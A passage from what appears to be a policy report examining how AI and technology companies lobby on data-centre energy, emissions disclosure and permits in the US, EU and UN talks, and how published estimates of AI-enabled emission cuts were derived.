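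The coalition also disputes that data centres are the main reason for rising electricity bills. *Data center industry confronts the affordability debate* (Colman, 2026) reports that the coalition's head, Josh Levi, promoted new research on the question in May 2026. The research deserves the same caution as any industry-commissioned study, but ageing power lines and higher gas prices also raise bills.

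Making data centres pay their own costs protects households but does not limit emissions, because a company can meet the pledge by building a gas plant at its own expense. Rules on reducing demand affect emissions more directly. Pausing some computing at a data centre during a shortage could mean the grid does not have to run its least efficient plants, or add a new plant that is needed only a few hours a year. If the site switches to diesel generators instead, emissions may rise.

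### Air-pollution rules

Data centres keep backup generators, mostly diesel, for power cuts. The EPA has proposed a rule that would let these generators avoid some clean-air requirements, according to *AI data centers are trying to avoid accountability*, an August 2026 campaign page by the legal group Earthjustice. Earthjustice also accuses the administration of letting developers start construction before they have air permits, and of ordering data centres to run their generators more often.

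Earthjustice has a stake in the dispute, since it threatened to sue xAI over gas turbines that it said had no permit. On its page, Earthjustice blames the administration and cites no request from an AI company. The companies would benefit from looser rules, but that alone does not show they asked for them.

The main concern with backup generators is local air quality, because their diesel engines release soot and nitrogen oxides close to people's homes. According to ICEF, a 100 MW data centre emits about 79 tonnes of CO2 an hour on diesel and 39 tonnes on average US grid power. Running on diesel for an extra 100 hours a year would therefore add only about 4,000 tonnes, or roughly 1% of the site's annual emissions.

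Rules for gas turbines matter more for the climate because turbines can supply a data centre all year. In January 2026 the EPA finalised nitrogen oxide limits for new turbines that were looser than those it proposed in 2024, and included a separate category for temporary turbines. The limits do not apply to CO2, but cheaper pollution controls and simpler permits make onsite gas power more attractive.

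### The finding that greenhouse gases endanger health

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to limit emissions from new cars and trucks, and supported later rules for other sources. The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026. In June 2025 it had separately proposed repealing its carbon limits for power plants, which matter more to data centres.

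Three of the technology companies had previously supported federal limits on greenhouse gases. In a 2022 brief to the Supreme Court, Google defended the EPA's authority to regulate these gases. In 2023 Microsoft backed parts of the agency's proposed power-plant rules through a business coalition, and Amazon signed a letter supporting strong emission standards for trucks.

These positions and InfluenceMap's written summaries of the three companies predate the repeal, so they do not show whether any of the companies tried to stop it. Opposing the repeal would have been politically riskier than signing a letter in 2023, because the companies now depend on the Trump administration for permits and for decisions on chip exports and government contracts.

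### Emissions disclosure

The largest technology companies once asked for federal rules on reporting emissions. In June 2021 Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and four other companies sent a joint letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, to support regular climate disclosures. The SEC adopted a rule in March 2024 that covered Scope 1 and 2 emissions but left out Scope 3, which makes up most of these companies' reported emissions.

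The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members included Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, sued to block the rule within days, although Alphabet and Amazon had asked for this kind of regulation. The SEC put the rule on hold and stopped defending it in March 2025.

Another source of data is at risk because the EPA proposed in September 2025 to end its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for most industries. The program requires any site that emits more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year to publish its emissions. A 100 MW gas plant emitting 480 grams per kilowatt-hour would pass that threshold in about three weeks at full output. Ending the program would make it harder to compare what onsite gas plants emit with what their permits allow.

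In December 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three data-centre operators to ask how their sites affect household electricity bills. Companies are not required to answer a letter from individual senators, unlike a subpoena from a committee.

The companies also disclose little about their lobbying on climate. InfluenceMap found that Google's reply to a voluntary environmental survey seemed to omit its membership of the US Chamber, while Amazon's reply named only one organisation. Microsoft's published report on its US trade associations and their climate positions did not mention that a Microsoft executive had a seat on the Chamber's board. InfluenceMap's *Meta Resolution Briefing* (2024) concluded that Meta appeared to have excluded important examples of its lobbying.

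### Are the companies obstructing climate policy?

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who campaigns on climate lobbying, said in 2021 that Big Tech had "refused to lift a finger to push comprehensive climate action in Congress". A more serious charge, that the companies obstruct climate policy, fits some of their federal lobbying better than the rest.

The Data Center Coalition asked a Republican Congress, and then a Republican Treasury, to keep tax credits for wind and solar that both wanted to reduce. The coalition's members had a financial interest in the credits.

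The evidence of obstruction is stronger for the companies' trade associations than for the companies themselves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon help fund the US Chamber of Commerce, which has used its resources to fight climate rules. Companies can reply that they join such groups for the groups' work on tax and trade, and that no member controls every position. Microsoft can also cite its published review of its associations' positions. This defence is weaker when a company has a seat on the group's board, because it can object before the group acts.

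The industry also lobbies against limits on data centres themselves, and Cama credits this with helping to keep a national moratorium off the agenda. Congressional leaders in both parties had their own reasons to reject one, including competition with China, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. Pressure on those leaders is growing. Voters approved restrictions on data centres in 46 of the 47 local and state ballot measures decided on 3 November 2026, according to Sierra Magazine's *The Data Center Buildout Will Soon Face Congressional Opposition*.

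A moratorium would probably cut emissions in the short run, but a company can oppose one and still support a carbon tax or clean-power standards. The companies respond to demands for a halt by saying that the country needs data centres to compete in AI and that they will pay for the power.

Requests for more power from any source could raise emissions the most. OpenAI proposed that the United States build 100 GW of capacity a year. If all the plants built in one year burned gas, they would emit about 250 million tonnes of CO2 annually, assuming they ran at 60% of full output and emitted 480 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is 17% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025. A company that asks for faster permits without asking for clean power leaves the choice of fuel to an administration that has favoured gas and coal.

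## What do AI companies ask of US states, Europe and the UN climate talks?

Outside Washington, AI companies and their trade associations mostly ask for faster permits, oppose electricity rates that apply only to data centres, and resist disclosing how much energy each site uses. They are more willing to accept rules on company-wide emissions, and Apple and Microsoft backed a California law stricter than the federal rule adopted in 2024. In the European Union, Microsoft and a trade association proposed a secrecy clause that the European Commission adopted almost word for word. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, the largest US technology companies did not join a non-binding pledge on clean AI.

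### Energy disclosure in California

California's AB 222, introduced in 2025, would have made companies report the energy used to train AI models. Committee amendments extended it to the energy models use after release, according to the California Assembly's analysis. AI developers still publish almost none of these figures.

The Sierra Club and groups campaigning for AI transparency supported the bill. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Bay Area Council argued in *Misguided Data Center Regulations Would Pull the Plug on California Digital Competitiveness* that the reporting rules threatened the state's technology industry. CalMatters (2025) notes that businesses in many industries have warned that regulation would drive them out of California, and that this warning often fails under scrutiny.

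The bill became much weaker as it moved through the legislature. Plural Policy's *AB 222* summarises a version that required data-centre owners to report their power usage effectiveness (PUE). A site can report a PUE of 1.2 whether it uses 10 GWh a year or 1,000, so PUE alone would not have shown how much electricity the site used. The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate.

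Technology companies spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in Sacramento, across all subjects, in the first half of 2025. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) counts the defeat of data-centre energy rules among the companies' biggest wins.

A 2026 bill, AB 1577, tried to address the industry's concerns about trade secrets. State and local agencies would have received energy data but could not have published figures that revealed a customer's consumption, according to the California Senate's analysis. Owners could also have sought exemptions for trade secrets. County governments and the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the bill, but TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Data Center Coalition still opposed it, so their objections went beyond the publication of figures.

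New Jersey has gone further with a 2026 law that requires data-centre operators to report to the state's utility regulator twice a year on their total energy use, the energy used for cooling and for computing, and their backup power supplies (Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*).

### Separate electricity rates

Another California bill, SB 57, as proposed, would have let the state's utility regulator set a separate rate for data centres, so that other customers did not pay for the power lines data centres need. In Santa Clara, where data centres use 60% of the city utility's power, the utility had raised rates by 5% to cover such costs, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The bill's final text only requires the regulator to study whether costs are shifting to other customers.

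In 2024 the utility AEP Ohio proposed that new data centres pay for at least 90% of the capacity they reserve, for at least ten years, even if they use less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, acting under their own names, joined the Data Center Coalition in backing a rival settlement, objecting to rules that singled out data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a revised version of the utility's plan, with a minimum of 85% for up to 12 years. Under this plan, a site that reserves 100 MW but uses only 50 MW pays for 85 MW.

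A minimum payment affects emissions as well as bills. It discourages developers from reserving power for projects they may never build, so utilities are less likely to build gas plants for demand that does not arrive. AEP Ohio later reported that data-centre requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

The industry was less successful in California in 2026. The Data Center Coalition spent roughly $60,000 opposing nearly every data-centre bill, according to the Comstock's article *Polls show voters are turning sharply against data centers*. State filings did not show Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft lobbying on the bills directly, because trade associations lobbied for them.

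In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed seven laws that require data-centre operators to disclose water use, pay for grid upgrades and undergo more environmental review (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) describes the package as a change from his earlier vetoes, made under growing public pressure.

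### California's climate disclosure law

Technology companies took a different position on SB 253, California's corporate climate disclosure law. The bill proposed in January 2023 required any company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue that does business in the state to publish its Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions and have an independent auditor check the figures.

Apple, Microsoft and Salesforce supported the bill, including the Scope 3 requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry's Western States Petroleum Association opposed it, arguing that large companies would have to demand emissions data from small suppliers that could not easily provide it.

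Newsom signed the law in October 2023. The final text kept all three scopes but made several concessions:

- Scope 1 and 2 reporting starts in 2026, and Scope 3 reporting a year later.
- Fines cannot exceed $500,000 a year.
- Companies face no fine for Scope 3 errors if they had a reasonable basis for the figures and disclosed them in good faith.

A 2024 amendment gave the state's air regulator six more months to write the rules. The regulator then set 10 August 2026 as the first reporting deadline.

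This is the clearest case of technology companies backing the stricter rule. The law covers Scope 3 emissions, which the SEC's 2024 disclosure rule left out. Apple and Microsoft already published their Scope 3 figures, so the law would cost them little and would make competitors publish theirs. But most of Microsoft's reported emissions are Scope 3, and supporting their inclusion exposed the company's weakest results to legal scrutiny. The US Chamber of Commerce, to which Microsoft belongs, sued in January 2024 to block the law.

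SB 253 relies on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so the dispute over how to count clean electricity will also affect what companies report in California. The law covers company totals and does not require figures for each data centre.

### Europe's reporting duty

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report each site's energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy every year. Equipment drawing a constant 500 kW uses about 4.4 GWh a year, so the rule covers sites far smaller than a hyperscale data centre.

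Article 12 of the directive requires operators to publish this information unless trade secret or confidentiality laws protect it. But under the same article, the EU's own database should be public only in aggregated form. The secrecy clause is in the detailed rules that the Commission had to write to put the duty into practice.

Article 5 of the 2024 rules requires the Commission and national governments to keep "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" confidential. The public can see national totals, but a town cannot use the database to look up how much electricity a local data centre uses. Local figures matter because data centres cluster. In the Dublin area they use about half of all electricity, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*.

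### Who wrote the secrecy clause?

The evidence of industry influence comes from documents examined by two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory, and published by the journalism organisation Investigate Europe. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces how the text changed. In its draft of December 2023, the Commission said it would publish the data "in aggregated form". In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article making all site-level information confidential. The final text of March 2024 included that article almost word for word.

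DigitalEurope's submission explained the purpose of the protection, warning that storing the figures in the Commission's database could lead to their release if competitors or campaign groups requested them. Microsoft wanted the protection to cover data held by national governments as well, so that people could not get it there instead.

The matching text is strong evidence that the two organisations shaped the clause. The earlier draft already planned to release only totals, so the Commission might not have published figures for every site even without the amendment. The amendment mainly blocked access to those figures on request. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the data confidential.

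Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection as a commercial secret. That seems better than a blanket rule. Competitors could use detailed, current power data to work out how quickly a company is installing AI chips, but they would learn much less from a yearly total published months later.

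The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal and that it analysed the consultation responses in the usual way. Sources close to the matter say the Commission fears operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. Even with the figures kept confidential, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, have reported, and the Commission considers only 80% of the reported data reliable. If the unreliable data are spread evenly, the EU has reliable figures for about 29% of eligible sites.

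Microsoft replied that it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. DigitalEurope did not respond to Investigate Europe.

In April 2026, a new draft of the EU's data-centre rules largely kept the secrecy clause. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the "unlawful" clause, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). AlgorithmWatch says Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German trade association Bitkom have cited the clause to ask for similar secrecy in German law.

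### Europe's newer proposals

The Commission adopted a scheme in September 2026 that grades data centres above 500 kW from A to G and will make some site-level information public. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council of national governments had two months to examine the rules, and that the first labels should appear in 2027. The labels will cover only a few indicators, and most of what operators report will remain secret.

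*EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the scheme. The adopted version counts nuclear as low-emission energy.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, raised several objections the same day (Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*):

- The scheme grades data centres in Finland and southern Spain by the same criteria, although hot weather makes cooling harder.
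- A site may improve its water grade by choosing cooling that uses more electricity.
- The measure of low-emission energy leaves out geothermal power, clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries.

The trade-off between water and electricity is real, because cooling a building by evaporating water takes less power than mechanical cooling. A common scale for Finland and Spain is easier to defend, because extra electricity used for cooling is still extra consumption, whatever the reason for it. CCIA's point about geothermal power is reasonable, but batteries supply clean electricity only if they were charged with it.

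The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027. The consultation runs until 14 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study began in early 2026 and lasts 24 months, so the Commission may propose the standards before the study ends.

The EU wants to expand the industry that these standards would cover. The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June 2026, aims to increase computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. It would speed up permits for new data centres, and lawmakers were still negotiating it in November, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports support from several European organisations. Others, mostly from outside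 the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory and fear losing access to the European cloud market, so their main objection concerns trade rather than climate.

The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If computing tripled, data centres would use about 2.5 times as much electricity even if the average PUE fell from 1.3 to 1.1, a large improvement. Efficiency standards can limit the increase, but emissions will depend mainly on where the extra power comes from.

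The European Commission appears to prefer voluntary green commitments for data centres. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up their expansion. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests by campaigners across Europe on 6 and 7 November to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres.

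Technology companies have asked Brussels for faster permits, as they have in Washington. Microsoft met an EU official in October 2025 and called for "capping deadlines" in permit procedures. In December the Commission proposed strict deadlines for environmental assessments of major projects and a 90-day limit on public consultation. The proposal was part of a wider effort to cut paperwork for business, so the timing does not prove that Microsoft caused the change.

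### The Antalya pledge

On 16 November 2026 the Turkish presidency of the COP31 climate talks and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a pledge on AI and the climate. The text of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* lists four actions for governments, companies and other organisations:

- power and build AI infrastructure sustainably
- design, manage or buy AI responsibly, including by reusing and recycling hardware
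- support the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts
- provide money and technical help for climate uses of AI, especially in developing countries

The pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Its four actions contain no emission limits or deadlines, and each comes with examples instead of requirements. One example is to raise the share of data centres running on "zero- and low-emission energy", but the main text does not define that phrase or specify whether yearly certificates count.

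Governments can also tick optional commitments in an annex. The strongest is to "progressively require" AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy. A government that ticks this one states only an interest in adding such a rule to its policies over time.

The pledge invites signatories to review their collective progress at each yearly climate conference until 2030, but it sets no target to measure progress against and no penalty for doing nothing. This is weaker than the description in ITU (2026), which said signatories "commit to measurable actions" and that yearly tracking would ensure accountability. When the presidency released the text in October, the World Resources Institute, which helps run the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, called for accountability in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026).

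The pledge had 90 endorsers at its launch, including nine countries. South Korea was the only major AI user among those countries, and China's Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Amazon declined to discuss the pledge but pointed to its own climate goals. The pledge remains open for signature until the next climate conference, at the end of 2027.

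The US companies' absence is weak evidence about their climate plans. They could have signed without changing anything, since all four large cloud and platform companies already buy clean electricity and publish emissions reports. Politics plausibly explains their absence, since President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the UN climate process and the companies depend on his administration for permits, but none of them has publicly given this reason.

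At the launch, UN climate chief Simon Stiell rejected one of the industry's main defences, saying, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now" (reported by Borenstein and McDermott).

### Do the companies ask for different things in different places?

The companies' requests vary more by subject than by place.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
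| Company-wide emissions | Several companies asked for federal disclosure rules, and Apple and Microsoft backed California's law | – |
| Energy use of each site | Trade associations opposed California's bills | Microsoft and DigitalEurope obtained the secrecy clause |
| Permits | Several companies asked for faster federal permits | Microsoft and Amazon asked for faster permits |
| Grid costs | Companies signed a voluntary federal pledge to pay but opposed a data-centre rate in Ohio | – |

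Microsoft supported compulsory reporting of company-wide emissions in California, then a few months later asked the EU to keep the energy use of each data centre secret. The two positions are compatible if the company wants to control which figures outsiders see. A company can lower its reported total emissions by buying clean power on distant grids, but residents and researchers can calculate a site's effect on the local grid from its electricity use.

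The companies also prefer voluntary commitments to binding ones. They promised President Trump they would cover their energy costs, but several opposed the Ohio rate that would commit data centres to long-term payments. Their objection to being singled out has some merit, since a large factory can also leave other customers to pay for unused equipment.

SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates corporate power, argues that large technology companies reuse the same lobbying tactics around the world (Silva and Norigami (2026), in *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards*). Its cases cover subjects such as AI regulation and platform workers' rights, not climate policy, but using the EU secrecy clause to seek similar treatment in Germany fits the pattern.

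Secrecy about individual sites also makes the industry's total emissions harder to estimate, because researchers such as the Harvard team have to assume how heavily data centres use their capacity.

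## How large are the emission cuts that AI is said to make possible, and where do the figures come from?

The main published estimates of the possible cuts range from 1 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year, well above the 0.35 to 0.5 billion tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. All of these estimates describe what could happen if people used AI very widely, and none is a forecast. The best-known figure, that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, began as one sentence about a consulting firm's experience with its clients. Most of the uses that companies and agencies cite involve specialised predictive models rather than chatbots.

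### The 5% to 10% claim

The figure comes from a 2021 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) article, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, by Degot, Duranton and colleagues. They wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI could reduce a company's emissions by 5% to 10%. They then applied those percentages to global emissions, about 53 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, and got a reduction of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions".

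That calculation assumes complete adoption. It also covers emissions from cattle, forest clearance and home boilers, which a consultancy learns little about from working with large companies. The article does not list the clients or explain how BCG arrived at the percentages.

BCG describes two projects, both of which cut emissions by less than 5%. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, and an oil and gas company by 1% to 1.5%. BCG explains that the steelmaker was already efficient and had carried out only some of the planned measures. A cut of 1% to 3% in global emissions would amount to 0.5 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

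Two years later, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher et al., 2023) made the claim more firmly. It cited the 2021 article as a study showing that "currently proven" uses could cut emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. The 2021 article had applied the 2030 date to an estimate of how much money companies could make, not to the emission cuts. According to BCG, Google commissioned and co-wrote the 2023 report.

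The 2023 report also defines AI broadly enough to include "advanced analytics" (statistical analysis of data), so some of the savings may need only ordinary software. For comparison, the report cites a Microsoft and PwC estimate of a 4% cut from four sectors, and a Capgemini survey in which executives expected AI to cut emissions by 15.9% within three to five years. The survey covered companies that had already used AI for climate purposes, so its figure reflects the optimism of early adopters.

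Google repeated the figure for years:

- In November 2023, Matias and Brandt (2023), in *Accelerating climate action with AI*, presented it on Google's blog as a result of the new report.
- In December, an opinion article by Google and BCG executives in Fortune (2023) introduced it with the words "research shows".
- Google's 2024 environmental report used it again, while disclosing that the company's own emissions had risen 48% since 2019, according to The Independent's *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*.
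- A 2025 policy paper aimed at the European Union gave the top of the range, "up to 10%", as ESG News' *Google Releases AI Policy Roadmap to Help EU Achieve Climate Neutrality* reports.

The energy analyst Ketan Joshi traced these references to the 2021 article. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) calls the figure an extrapolation from seemingly anecdotal evidence, which is fair. AI could still cut emissions by 5%, but this claim gives little reason to expect it.

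### How the IEA built its estimate

The IEA used a more careful method in 2025. Its "Widespread Adoption Case" takes existing uses of AI, estimates from case studies how much energy each one saves, and scales the savings up to whole sectors. In simplified form, the calculation for each use is:

**saving = emissions from the activity × share that adopts the tool × saving where adopted**

Suppose heating and cooling a group of buildings causes 1,000 million tonnes of emissions, and an AI control system saves 10% wherever it runs. If only 40% of the buildings have the digital equipment it needs, and half of those install it, the saving is 20 million tonnes, or 2% of the total rather than the headline 10%.

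The case assumes that governments and companies overcome many of today's barriers but that some will remain, such as missing digital infrastructure in some regions, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. Road freight shows the effect of these remaining barriers. Self-driving trucks have saved 10% to 20% of fuel and AI-assisted driving 2% to 10%, but the IEA's estimate for all road freight is only about 4%, according to Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of the agency's report.

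The IEA estimates in *AI and climate change* that AI could cut emissions from industry, transport and buildings by a total of 1,400 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, without counting any scientific breakthroughs. That is around 5% of the energy-related emissions the agency expects that year, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The uses include better routes and driving, which save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's energy, and smarter control of heating and air conditioning, which saves about 10%. The IEA expects energy savings of 8% across light industry, which includes electronics and machinery.

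Case studies are better evidence than a consultant's general impression, but they probably overstate typical results. Companies are more likely to publicise a project that worked than one that saved nothing, and the first users of a tool are often those with the most to gain. Some of the savings credited to AI may instead have come from new sensors or closer attention to waste.

The full report, the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), acknowledges contributions from Google and Microsoft. Its reviewers included staff of Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as independent specialists in data-centre energy such as Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet. The technology companies' involvement is a reason to check the assumptions, but it is not evidence that they changed the results.

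### Power plants

The IEA estimates that AI could also prevent 850 million tonnes of CO2 a year by helping coal and gas plants burn less fuel. It calls this a 3% improvement in average efficiency, but it must mean three percentage points, for example from 40% to 43%, because it also says the plants would produce 6% to 8% more electricity from the same fuel. This saving cannot simply be added to the 1,400 million tonnes, because homes and factories that use less electricity also reduce the fuel that power plants burn.

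The same adoption case includes a change that could raise emissions. Better maintenance would let power plants run four years longer, postponing the retirement of 170 GW of coal plants. If these coal plants ran half the time, they would emit about 660 million tonnes a year. Emissions would be about 370 million tonnes higher than if efficient gas plants had replaced them, and about 660 million tonnes higher than if nuclear, wind or solar had. Longer lives for 170 GW of wind and solar plants would offset part of this increase. The IEA presents the delay mainly as a saving on investment, and says it could avoid committing countries to new plants for decades.

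### What happens if adoption is half as wide

In the IEA's model, the 1,400 million tonnes is four times what data centres would emit in 2035 in its central projection, which puts them at 350 million tonnes. Its projection for rapid AI growth puts data centres at up to 500 million tonnes. Because the saving is proportional to adoption, halving adoption halves the saving:

| Adoption, compared with the IEA's case | Saving (million tonnes) | Net cut if data centres emit 350 | Net cut if data centres emit 500 |
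|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,400 | 1,050 | 900 |
| Half | 700 | 350 | 200 |
| A quarter | 350 | 0 | −150 |
| A tenth | 140 | −210 | −360 |

At half the assumed adoption, AI would still save more emissions than data centres produce. The savings would equal data-centre emissions at a quarter of the assumed adoption in the central projection, and at just over a third in the rapid one. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because it counts the emissions of all data centres against AI, not just AI's share.

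Other terms besides adoption are uncertain, and modest errors compound. If adoption reaches half the assumed level, conventional software would have delivered a quarter of the savings anyway, and a rebound effect cancels 30% of the rest, the saving is 700 × 0.75 × 0.7, or about 370 million tonnes. That roughly equals data centres' emissions in the central projection and is less than their emissions in the rapid one. These discounts are illustrative, but none is extreme.

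### Why a potential is not a forecast

A potential emission cut is the cut that would result if certain conditions held, whether or not anyone expects them to. The IEA calculates, for example, that lowering the share of wind and solar power wasted in 2035 by one percentage point would avoid about 120 million tonnes of CO2. This calculation is not evidence that AI will achieve that improvement.

The agency makes the same point about its total, writing that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption of these uses and that their combined effect could be marginal even in 2035. Some uses could also raise emissions, for instance if self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains and buses.

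Comparing the emission savings from AI with data-centre emissions means comparing a best case with something close to an expected outcome. Companies have already ordered chips, signed leases and begun construction for data centres that they expect to be profitable. The savings depend on decisions by thousands of utilities, factories, building owners and haulage firms, many of which lack the data or staff to use AI tools.

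Newer evidence supports this caution. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are adopting AI slowly and unevenly while data centres expand. An IEA survey found that energy companies' greatest shortage was of digital skills. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity use, which makes it harder to train and apply models elsewhere.

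### The 2026 estimate

In its 2026 report, the IEA estimates the potential savings in energy instead of emissions. It says well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy consumers and businesses use worldwide, if the barriers to those uses are removed. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use in 2030.

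That ratio doesn't apply directly to emissions, because the 13 exajoules include petrol, gas and coal as well as electricity. If the saved energy were about as carbon-intensive as the world's energy mix, saving it would avoid 3% of the 35 billion tonnes of CO2 that fuel burning released in 2024, or about 1 billion tonnes. Halving adoption would reduce that to about 500 million tonnes, still above the central projection for data centres' emissions.

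The savings estimate leaves out the extra energy that people and businesses will use if AI makes economies grow faster. In its 2026 report, the agency estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. A 3% saving would outweigh the lower end of that range but not the upper end.

### Stern's three sectors

The highest detailed estimate comes from Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, and colleagues there and at the consultancy Systemiq. Their 2025 paper in *npj Climate Action* found that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035, according to the university's announcement. The paper covers power, food and transport, which together cause about half of the world's emissions.

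The method differs from the IEA's. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up, which produces an S-shaped curve. The researchers drew such curves for solar and wind power, electric vehicles and alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and dairy), using the history of earlier technologies. They then estimated how much faster each would spread with help from AI. Romani (2025), in *What is AI's role in the climate transition*, a co-author's account written before publication, gives the results by sector:

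| Sector | Yearly cut by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Food | about 3 | Alternative proteins replace up to half of meat and dairy |
| Power | about 1.8 | Wind and solar farms produce more, and grids use them better |
| Transport | about 0.6 | People share more journeys and buy electric vehicles sooner |

These cuts add up to 5.4 billion tonnes, the top of the published range, and more than half comes from food. The researchers expect alternative proteins to reach 8% to 14% of the market without AI's help. With it, they assume 18% to 33% in an "ambitious" scenario and 27% to 50% in a "highly ambitious" one. AI might help scientists design better proteins, but such growth would also require factories, lower prices and billions of people willing to change their diet within ten years. If the cut from food is proportional to the market share that AI adds,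 a total share of 33% instead of 50% would reduce it from 3 billion to about 1.6 billion tonnes.

The power estimate assumes that AI can raise the output of wind and solar farms, relative to their maximum, by as much as 20%. Romani mentions a Google DeepMind project that raised the value of wind energy by 20%, but this is a different measure. Better forecasts let a wind farm promise its electricity in advance and sell it for more, without making the turbines produce more.

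Romani puts the extra emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year. Excluding food, the remaining cut of 2.4 billion tonnes would still be larger than the high estimate. If adoption were also half of what is assumed, the cut would be 1.2 billion tonnes, which is more than the low estimate but less than the high one.

The researchers did not count rebound effects. They argue that their total is probably too low, because it leaves out half the world's emissions and any knock-on effects between sectors. They also say that markets alone are unlikely to direct AI towards these uses, so their result depends on government action as well as the technology. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, 2024), a guest article on Google's website, had made a similar case, though this does not show that Google influenced the numbers.

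### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Baseline | Adoption assumed | Source of the key numbers | Yearly cut (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degot and colleagues, for BCG | All emissions around 2020 | Complete | Experience with unnamed clients | 2.6–5.3 |
| IEA, 2025 | Energy-related CO2 in 2035 | Wide, with some barriers remaining | Case studies | 1.4 |
| IEA, 2026 | World final energy use | Wide, with barriers overcome | Documented uses | about 1 (converted from 13 exajoules) |
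| Stern and colleagues | Normal spread of clean technologies to 2035 | Ambitious to highly ambitious | Past adoption curves and scenarios | 3.2–5.4 |

BCG's and Stern's ranges nearly coincide, but neither is evidence for the other, because BCG applied one percentage to every source of emissions, while more than half of Stern's upper figure comes from changes in diet. The IEA's totals are lower largely because they count existing ways to save energy and leave out food. They are the most useful of the four for judging today's AI, as long as readers remember that they depend on successful policy.

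The estimates are also cited in support of one another, so several prominent documents can rest on the same two or three calculations. For example, Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, cited both the IEA and Stern in a *Nature* commentary arguing that AI would bring a net climate benefit.

### Joshi's audit of 154 claims

Joshi's 2026 report examines which kind of AI the claims refer to and what evidence accompanies them. Generative AI, such as chatbots, produces text, images, video or code. Predictive AI forecasts, classifies or optimises, such as by estimating tomorrow's wind output or spotting a gas leak in a satellite image. Joshi argues that companies call both "AI" to credit energy-intensive chatbots with the benefits of much smaller predictive models.

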